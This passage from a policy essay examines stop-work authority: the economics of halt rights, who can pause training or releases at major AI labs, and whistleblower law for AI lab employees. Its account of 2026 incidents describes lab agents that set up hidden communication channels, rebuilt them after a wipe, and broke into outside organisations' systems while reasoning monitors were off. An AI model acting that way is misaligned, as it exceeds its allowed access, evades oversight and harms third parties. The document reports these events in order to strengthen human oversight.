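Real workers don't do these sums, and many care about their colleagues and neighbors for their own sake, which adds to *b*. The model also assumes that the worker judges *p* correctly. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon thought the well was sealed, and better incentives would not have corrected that mistake. Companies can also set the wrong threshold. If outsiders would bear $450 million of the $500 million loss, a company that counts only its own $50 million will want work stopped only when *p* reaches 2%, ten times the threshold that would be best for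 everyone.

### Which measures narrow the gap

Protection against reprisal lowers *c*, the worker's loss from a false stop, but halving *c* only reduces the worker's threshold from 50% to 33%. To reach 0.2% through protection alone, the company would have to cut *c* to about 1/500 of the benefit of a correct stop. No anti-retaliation policy can do that, because much of the loss is embarrassment.

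Rewarding only correct stops has a similar problem. The reward would have to be 499 times what a worker loses by being wrong. Such a large reward would also tempt people to exaggerate a danger, or to let one develop so they could catch it.

Rewarding every good-faith stop, including the false ones, works much better. If the worker receives a benefit *r* either way, the threshold becomes (*c* − *r*) / (*b* + *c*). With *b* and *c* still equal, a reward worth 90% of *c* lowers the threshold to 5%, and 99.6% of *c* lowers it to 0.2%. Sincere public thanks might be enough to offset a little embarrassment. Chevron did something like this for the crane operator whose load turned out to be safe. But if *r* is larger than *c*, the worker gains from stopping even when there is no danger, so a cash bonus for each stop would be a bad idea.

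An employer could instead punish workers for staying silent. This would make stopping work relatively more attractive, but a worker who expects to be punished for ignoring a warning sign has a reason to claim he never saw it. Investigators would then learn less after an accident.

Changing the decision a worker has to make can help more than changing the rewards. Written shutdown criteria lower *c* because most of the blame for a needless stop falls on the criteria instead of the worker. At the water utility, workers could hand over a job without claiming it was dangerous, so *c* was close to zero. It is also usually close to zero for a needless pull of the andon cord.

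A quick check, such as the crane crew's new measurement, also closes the gap, because afterward *p* is close to either zero or one, and the worker and the company want the same thing. This only works for dangers that someone can check quickly.

### The bystander effect

When several workers see something unsafe, each may wait for someone else to act. Michael Allen of the RAD Group told Safety+Health that they "all assume someone else is going to take care of it".

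Suppose 20 people pass a hazard and each has a 10% chance of acting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody acts is about 12%. If seeing others walk past reduces each person's chance to 2%, the chance that nobody acts rises to about 67%. A halt right held by everyone can therefore fail badly if people copy one another's inaction.

The death of Steven McCluskey at Davis station looks like an example, though not a simple one. Riders passed a stop button for more than twenty minutes. According to Perez, they were using the staircase beside the escalator, two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. So at least two people were willing to do something, but they didn't press the button.

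Fear of reprisal cannot explain this, since a rider would have risked almost nothing by pressing the button. Riders may not have noticed it, or may have thought only staff could use it. Some probably didn't realize how serious the situation was. Some may have been waiting for others to act, but the record doesn't show whether they held back for that reason or because they didn't know about the button.

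Such passivity is unusual in other kinds of emergency. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. But a fight is easier to recognize than an entrapment, and people know roughly how to break one up. After Boston's publicity campaign, a fellow rider did press the button when the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026).

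It also helps if someone has the job of responding. At Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, a person with a pushcart fell backward on an escalator, and the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026). One quick response doesn't prove much, but a station manager can't easily assume that someone else will handle the problem. A work crew could likewise name one person for each job who must decide whether it is safe to continue, while everyone else keeps the right to stop it.

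### Do halt rights reduce accidents?

None of these studies compared accident rates before and after a company introduced a halt right, compared similar sites with and without one, or ran a controlled trial. They show when people speak up, but give only indirect evidence of whether speaking up makes anyone safer.

The closest evidence comes from behavior-based safety programs, in which observers watch how their colleagues work. *Behavior-based safety 2022* describes a Cambridge University analysis of monthly incident figures and more than 1.3 million observations from 88 clients of DEKRA, a safety consultancy. Programs with a limited number of dedicated observers appeared more effective than those that encouraged every employee to take part. This fits the idea that people act more reliably when the task is clearly theirs. But observing colleagues is different from halting a job, and companies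 that assign dedicated observers may be better run in other ways.

Training people to be more assertive has a disappointing record. Havinga and colleagues note that some aviation courses made trainees more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises. But reviews of crew resource management, the wider training these courses belong to, had not found that it improved safety. Speaking up may be less useful if the person in charge doesn't listen.

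Some practitioners prefer to solve problems before the job begins. JPT's *Safe To Start* describes researchers who reexamined serious events that investigators had blamed on a failure to stop work. The researchers traced each job back through the departments that had planned and supplied it, looking for earlier chances to remove the risk. They report two cases in which this method reduced the number of events. Two cases without a comparison group are weak evidence, though the approach is consistent with the Chemical Safety Board's preference for planning the job well.

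Before-and-after figures from a single site can also mislead. The RAD Group, a consulting firm, says one client's division cut its lost-time accidents by 82% in the year after the firm assessed its culture and designed changes. The division had been doing badly, which is presumably why it sought help, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even without any changes.

Major accidents are so rare that a good study of them would be difficult. Suppose 100 refineries adopt a halt right and 100 similar ones do not. Each refinery without the right has a 2% chance of a major fire each year, and the right prevents a quarter of those fires. After ten years, we would expect 20 fires in the group without the right and 15 in the group with it, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

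Minor injuries are common enough to study, but counting them does little to help predict explosions. The count can even rise when safety improves, because workers who feel free to speak up also report more injuries. A comparison group would also be hard to find if stop-work policies are nearly as common as the 97% in the RAD survey suggests.

A company could more easily test ways to make an existing policy work. It might guarantee full pay during stops, or thank workers for stops that prove unnecessary, and introduce the change at its sites in random order. Researchers could then count stops, near misses, and hazards confirmed by independent inspectors. Norway's offshore petroleum industry had no fatal accidents in 2025, but Havtil counted 32 near misses that could have become major accidents. Researchers could measure changes in near misses, but even with 32 a year across a whole industry,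 a clear answer would take several years.

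## Who can halt training or release at AI labs now

A new worker on an American drilling platform has more formal power to stop work than a senior safety researcher at an AI lab. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not let an ordinary employee halt a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Senior managers make those decisions, though at some labs a board or committee can overrule them.

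Some of the people around those managers can only advise a halt. Others can delay a decision, for example by asking for more tests. A few hold a veto, so the lab cannot go ahead without their consent.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the report's analysis is adequate and whether the development and deployment plans that depend on it may go ahead.

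The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, an apparent veto, but the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive and does not specify who may dismiss the officer. The officer also has no equivalent of the personal license that a nuclear operator can cite when resisting a manager.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterward. The one exception is when Anthropic judges that AI is creating a high risk across the industry, and its case for going ahead depends heavily on how little its own models add to that risk. Both bodies must then approve the report. A veto makes sense here because almost any lab can point to a less careful rival. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the case relies on that argument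 enough to require approval.

Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot delay anything, and they may finish after management has approved the report.

Timing also weakens these checks. Anthropic may start using a new model internally between reports and explain the decision in the next one. If it concludes that certain risks from the model are significantly greater than those from earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The officer still has to approve relevant deployments, but the board and the trust may be reviewing a model that is already in use.

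Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted Risk Report, so they can check management's reasoning.

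This channel is for reporting breaches of the policy. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous has no breach to report if the company followed every procedure, and even a justified report does not suspend the work.

Anthropic used to have a firmer rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group, explains that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of February 2026 replaced this with promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

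- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if the race is close and some competitors are careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this doesn't give anyone inside the company a right to demand one.

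The company justified the change by arguing that if one lab stops while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument against a unilateral pause that could last for years, but a much weaker one against stopping for a few weeks to fix a security problem, since the lab would fall only slightly behind.

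### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives all final decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews test results and recommends what to do. Management appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, so the group has no veto. It also has no reliable power of delay, because the framework specifies that it cannot "filibuster". Its recommendations are supposed to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", whereas nuclear inspectors are meant to be independent of cost and schedule.

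OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, reports that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company and can require safety measures, including halting a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power as a condition of the restructuring.

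The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a safety body at an AI lab can hold up a release, although it doesn't include the names of the models, the committee's reasons for objecting or the length of the delays.

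The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced a new member with relevant technical experience, Paul Christiano, who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run, because OpenAI has not published how it defines the "safety and security" decisions the committee oversees.

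The framework also sets a shutdown criterion in advance, as the Chemical Safety Board wanted refineries to do. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

That promise is voluntary. OpenAI uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with California and European law. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it has no equivalent commitment to stop development. It refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides.

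OpenAI's employees may report violations and ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. With that summary, they can find out when management has overridden the recommendation. But they cannot stop the work while someone investigates their concern.

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Risk specialists may learn more by working alongside the people who build models, but they may also find it harder to give those people bad news.

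### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new alert procedure comes closer than anything else at these labs to giving working staff shutdown authority. OpenAI says its safety, security and research teams must pause the flagged activity themselves if they cannot dismiss the alert in time, but *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic.

Under this rule, someone who wants to continue a run after an alarm has to show that the alarm is false, whereas normally someone who wants to stop a run has to persuade others that it is dangerous.

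Suppose a lab gets 20 alerts a year that nobody can dismiss in time, and 19 are false. If each false alert pauses a run for six hours, the lab loses 114 hours of training, less than five days, and catches the one real breach. That seems worthwhile if a breach could force a halt of several weeks.

But the teams have this authority only after an automated monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's account describes no similar rule for an engineer worried by something the monitors missed. It also does not specify whether a manager may overrule the teams or who can authorize a restart.

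| Person or body | Power | What the published rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Final decision | What happens if they disagree |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Veto, if the case depends heavily on risks from rivals | Who judges when the veto applies |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Final decision, which the board can reverse | When someone else may decide |
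| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Whether management must explain a rejection |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay and veto over releases | Whether it can stop training |
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | Pause after an unresolved alert | Who may overrule them or restart |
| Ordinary employees at both labs | Reporting concerns | Whether work ever stops during an investigation |

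### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three labs' frameworks are less specific about who decides. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allows the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after an "appropriate" governance body accepts the safety case. It lists several internal councils as examples of bodies that review the company's response plans. The governance body can therefore block a release, but the framework does not specify which council makes the final decision or whether any of them could stop training.

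Meta's framework from the same month commits the company to stop developing a model if it poses a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce. A leadership team approves releases, but the framework does not name its members. xAI's August 2025 framework describes temporarily shutting down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, but it doesn't specify who would give the order.

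### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not easily predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.

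Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%, against a median of 18%) and was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in any detail.

The low governance scores are the hardest to excuse, because any company can write down who is allowed to stop a training run, while measuring the risk from a new model may require science that doesn't exist yet. The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that copied the best governance practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 75%.

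Stelling and colleagues caution that their scores involve judgment and cover written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, then gave its trust more power over outside reviews. Anthropic would probably score lower on its pause policy if it were assessed again. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

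### Warning signs at OpenAI from May to July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July had been behaving suspiciously for two months. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel created by the UN General Assembly, write that engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Not For Private Gain gives more of the sequence:

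- **May:** Agents that were supposed to be working separately began exchanging messages. A team noticed, but did not realize what it meant.
- **June 27:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **July 4:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which also wiped the agents' message board.
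- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed the evaluations, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.
- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

A halt right would probably not have helped in May, because the people who saw the traffic didn't think it was dangerous. The Deepwater Horizon crew similarly didn't see the pressure test results as a sign of danger.

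In June the responders considered stopping but decided against it. It is not publicly known whether anyone disagreed. If someone did, a right to halt the evaluation might have prevented the attack; otherwise, OpenAI needed better information or a stricter rule. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations, so the responders had less information than they could have had. One employee later said that related incidents had been "happening for a while", and staff who see many harmless oddities can easily assume the next one is harmless too.

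The restart on July 7 may have been the clearest mistake. OpenAI had repaired the server but did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Operators of the Salem nuclear plant made a similar error in 1983 when they restarted it with faulty breakers. A rule like the one that now governs restarts at American nuclear plants would have required OpenAI to ask why the server had crashed.

### The training pauses

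OpenAI stopped several activities at different times. Immediately after the incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume, which is much closer to the nuclear approach. The longer pauses were in addition to this one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
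| What prompted the pause | The Hugging Face incident, and evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a British government test |
| What stopped | RL training on the latest models intended for deployment; the largest planned RL run; many jobs involving Astra | Some training of unreleased models |
| How long | Two weeks for the RL training; the largest run restarted on August 28 | Several weeks |

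Neither OpenAI's account nor Nolan's report on Anthropic identifies who decided to pause. Under the companies' own rules, the decision would have fallen to the chief executive at OpenAI, and to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. No public evidence indicates that a safety employee ordered either pause or that a board forced one.

OpenAI's explanations also differ in emphasis. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training. The company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reports, and it also cited the threshold in its framework. The difference matters because a written threshold should trigger a halt whoever is in charge, whereas a pause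 that depends on the chief executive's alarm might not happen under someone less easily alarmed.

The threshold did have some effect. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI acted before it was sure, but it let some Astra training and testing continue under stricter security, although the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

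OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold, and the company released it that month. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards when it needed them, even though it had promised to update the framework before any model reached this level. OpenAI can argue that its safeguards were strong enough by the time of release, but it also decided what would count as strong enough.

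Anthropic's pause is harder to explain by its written policy, which no longer contained a general promise to stop. Anthropic still halted some training for at least two weeks, the length of OpenAI's RL pause. A framework's wording is therefore a poor guide to what a lab will do in a crisis, whether or not it promises a halt.

OpenAI's disclosure also helped prompt Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

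Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism seems fair, since both labs stopped after their models had reached outside systems, and neither has given its staff a general right to demand an earlier pause next time.

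### What staff say

Lab employees have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, but they mostly ask their companies or governments to act and rarely describe any power of their own to do so. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition saying that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

Even senior researchers write as though they have to persuade someone else. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but said he believed the company was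 trying its best. Resigning can draw attention to a risk, but it doesn't stop a training run, and the lab loses someone who might have noticed the next problem.

Two other OpenAI researchers who signed the petition also sought action beyond their company, Axios reports. Leo Gao compared a coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Under the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, even a majority of staff could not block a release.

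The bodies that can block a release have less clear power over internal use. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has its clearest authority over releases, and the company's Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models it has deployed externally. Anthropic's board and trust may hear about an internal deployment only after it has begun. If labs use their most powerful models only internally, the people best placed to refuse a release will have fewer chances to do so.

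## Legal protection for AI lab employees

Suppose a lab in San Francisco plans to release a model. Its procedures require a safety researcher to sign a statement that the safeguards against biological weapons work. In some tests the model gave useful help with one step in making a dangerous virus, so the researcher declines to sign. A manager finds a colleague who will, and the lab releases the model on schedule. Two weeks later the company dismisses the researcher for poor performance.

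If the researcher also wrote to a manager about the danger, California law would probably protect that message, but it protects the refusal to sign only if taking part in the release would have been illegal. A researcher in New York would have a better case. None of the American laws would have delayed the release.

### Why the ordinary right to refuse fits badly

The federal right to refuse work covers workers who reasonably fear their own death or serious injury and have no time to call OSHA. It did not cover the researcher, who was in no physical danger at a desk and had a week to call. Calling OSHA would not have helped much, because the agency handles hazards to employees and does not decide whether a product is safe for the public.

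Even a very large danger to the public does not satisfy this test. Suppose the researcher believes the release has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths, but if the victims could be anyone in the world, the researcher's own chance of dying is about 1 in 800 million.

The danger is also much easier to dispute than that of the weak mesh at the Whirlpool plant. Specialists can disagree in good faith about whether a model's partial help makes an attack more likely, and the company can point to a colleague who looked at the same results and signed. Any harm might come a year later, through a stranger's misuse of the model.

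The National Labor Relations Act does not fit much better, because it generally covers only joint action over employees' own working conditions. In 2004 the labor board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their concern was for the residents. Safety researchers who jointly refused to approve a model in order to protect the public could lose their case for the same reason.

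### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects "covered employees" of companies that train the largest models. The act defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only if the model does one of three things:

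- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The researcher's fear fits the first of these. But the act does not specify how likely a "material" risk has to be, so someone who puts the chance at 1% cannot be sure of protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, warns that this uncertainty may discourage reporting. It also notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large.

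It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors are not covered, although labs often hire them to test models. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

The remedies are better than those for most American workers. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can also grant temporary relief, which might include reinstating the employee while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

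Even with this burden of proof, an employer and employee can give very different accounts of a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

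SB 53 protects disclosures of information, so the company in the example could argue that it dismissed the researcher for not completing a required task. If the researcher refused and gave the reasons in the same email, a court would have to decide whether the refusal or the reasons led to the dismissal. The researcher would be in a stronger position if they reported the test results separately, in writing, before declining to sign.

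California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, prohibits employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a law or regulation. SB 53 makes this protection more useful because the state can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework ruled out a release until the safeguards had passed certain tests, and they had failed, a researcher who refused to work on the release could claim to have refused to take part in a violation.

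That argument is plausible but has weaknesses. A California appeals court held in 2019 that the refused activity must actually be unlawful, so the law would not protect an employee who made an honest mistake about what the framework requires. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks and found that many are too vague to violate clearly. A lab can also rewrite its framework before a release, which gives it a lot of control over which refusals the law protects.

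### New York and Illinois

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act has no whistleblower protections. The bill originally had some, but an amendment removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York researchers may still be better protected than Californian ones, because the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is unusually broad. It protects employees who report, object to or refuse to take part in any activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to threaten the employee, and the activity can be legal.

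As worded, the law covers declining to sign off on a dangerous model, but a court might find a 1% chance of an attack too speculative to be "substantial and specific". The law wouldn't help the researcher in San Francisco, though a colleague doing the same job in a New York office could use it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain refusals prohibited* protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity they believe in good faith would break a state or federal law. Employees who are honestly mistaken about the law can still have a valid claim, but danger alone is not grounds for one. The state's new AI safety act, signed in July 2026, will give employees another law to cite from January 2027. It also adds protection for employees who report violations of the act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. However, few frontier lab employees probably work in Illinois.

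### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector workers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies such as Google and Meta if they report that the company has misled investors. To qualify, a safety researcher concerned about a virus would have to present the problem as one of misleading shareholders.

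U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

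Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with the authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate the misconduct". The bill covers only lawful acts in providing information or assisting an investigation, so it protects an employee who informs the person with the power to stop a release, but not an employee who personally stops one.

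An employee who suffered reprisal would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The committees responsible for the defense bill were still receiving lobbying letters about that bill in October, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026),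 so the protections were still a proposal then.

A rival proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, could leave some employees worse off. It would protect only those who report violations of federal law, and for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the weak whistleblower section a serious defect, though one of the draft's two sponsors has signaled she may be willing to fix it.

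The draft exempts general laws such as New York's section 740, so they would remain in force. But if it overrode SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, a Californian who refused to take part in breaching that framework might no longer be refusing to break a law.

Even the stronger federal bill requires the danger to be "substantial and specific", which is hard to show for a new kind of risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a looser test for a government-run AI project: employees would need only a reasonable belief that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This test suits uncertain evidence much better, but it might be too broad, since almost any leak about a model's weaknesses could arguably reduce the risk a little.

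### The European Union

A researcher in Paris or Munich has more protection against dismissal, because most EU countries require an employer to have a valid reason for dismissing an established employee. However, refusing a lawful instruction can be a valid reason.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reasonably believes that the lab skipped this work can report it internally or to the authorities. If the authorities don't act in time, or the danger to the public is imminent, the employee may go to the press.

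The directive covers contractors, job applicants and managers as well as employees. LawAI points out that, unlike SB 53, it also covers family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

Like the American AI laws, the directive protects reporting. A separate EU directive on workplace safety, from 1989, comes closer to protecting employees who halt work. It allows employees to take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences of a serious and imminent danger to workers or other people if they cannot reach the responsible superior. The employer may not penalize them for this unless they were careless or negligent.

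That rule might help an engineer who is alone at 3 a.m., sees an AI agent attacking a hospital's computers, and shuts the agent down, but it would not help someone who refuses to sign a form while the manager is down the hall. It is unclear whether courts across the EU would count members of the public as "other persons" under a workplace safety law, although the British tribunal in the chef's case did.

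| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies | Does it protect refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit, temporary court orders, legal fees | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit; penalty of up to $10,000 | Yes, if the activity would be illegal |
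| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay | Yes, for either reason |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Security lapses; violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No |
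| EU whistleblower directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or authorities; the public in some cases | Interim relief, compensation under national law | No |

In the United States, an employee who cancelled a training run without permission, rather than only refusing to work on it, would have very little legal protection. The employer could call it sabotage, and the employee might face a lawsuit or even prosecution for damaging the company's systems.

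### Shares, contracts and visas

AI researchers receive much of their pay in company shares, which typically vest (become theirs) over several years. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that he was risking nearly $2 million in shares that had already vested. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares, and it released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

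This change does not protect unvested shares, which an employee normally loses on dismissal. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and has a $2.4 million share grant that vests evenly over four years. A researcher dismissed after two years loses $1.2 million in shares. If the researcher is out of work for a year and wins under the federal bill, double back pay on the salary comes to $600,000, half the value of the lost shares. A court might count the shares in the back pay or damages, but the bill does not specify this.

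SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. But it does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent, so a confidentiality agreement may still keep a researcher from warning the public directly.

Foreign researchers have another reason to keep quiet. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for skilled staff, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under the federal bill, a complainant might have to wait 180 days before going to court, so a fired researcher could have to leave about four months before being able to sue. Illinois law counts certain immigration-related threats as reprisal, according to the National Law Review.

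### Managers

The National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, including people who use their own judgment to assign work to others or discipline them. A researcher who leads a team of five could easily be a supervisor under this definition. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who help make and carry out company policy.

A lab that gave a researcher authority to block a release could argue that the researcher had become a manager and lost the act's protection. SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill do not exclude managers, so senior safety staff have more reason than junior colleagues to rely on reporting laws.

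## Proposals for halt authority in AI labs, and how well the model carries over

None of the laws that protect lab employees would pause a training run while someone checks whether it is dangerous, but several recent proposals would. The simplest came from a commenter on an online forum, who wondered whether top AI labs could adopt something like stop-work authority, so that employees at any level could halt work they thought unsafe. Another participant called this a dream, but several steps away. The suggestion specifies who may stop work, but not what counts as unsafe or who may restart it.

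### A halt that any technical employee can start

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a much more detailed version for a hypothetical project in which the US government itself develops advanced AI. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected it might create an extreme and imminent risk. For example, the model might be pursuing its own goals or trying to break out of its training environment.

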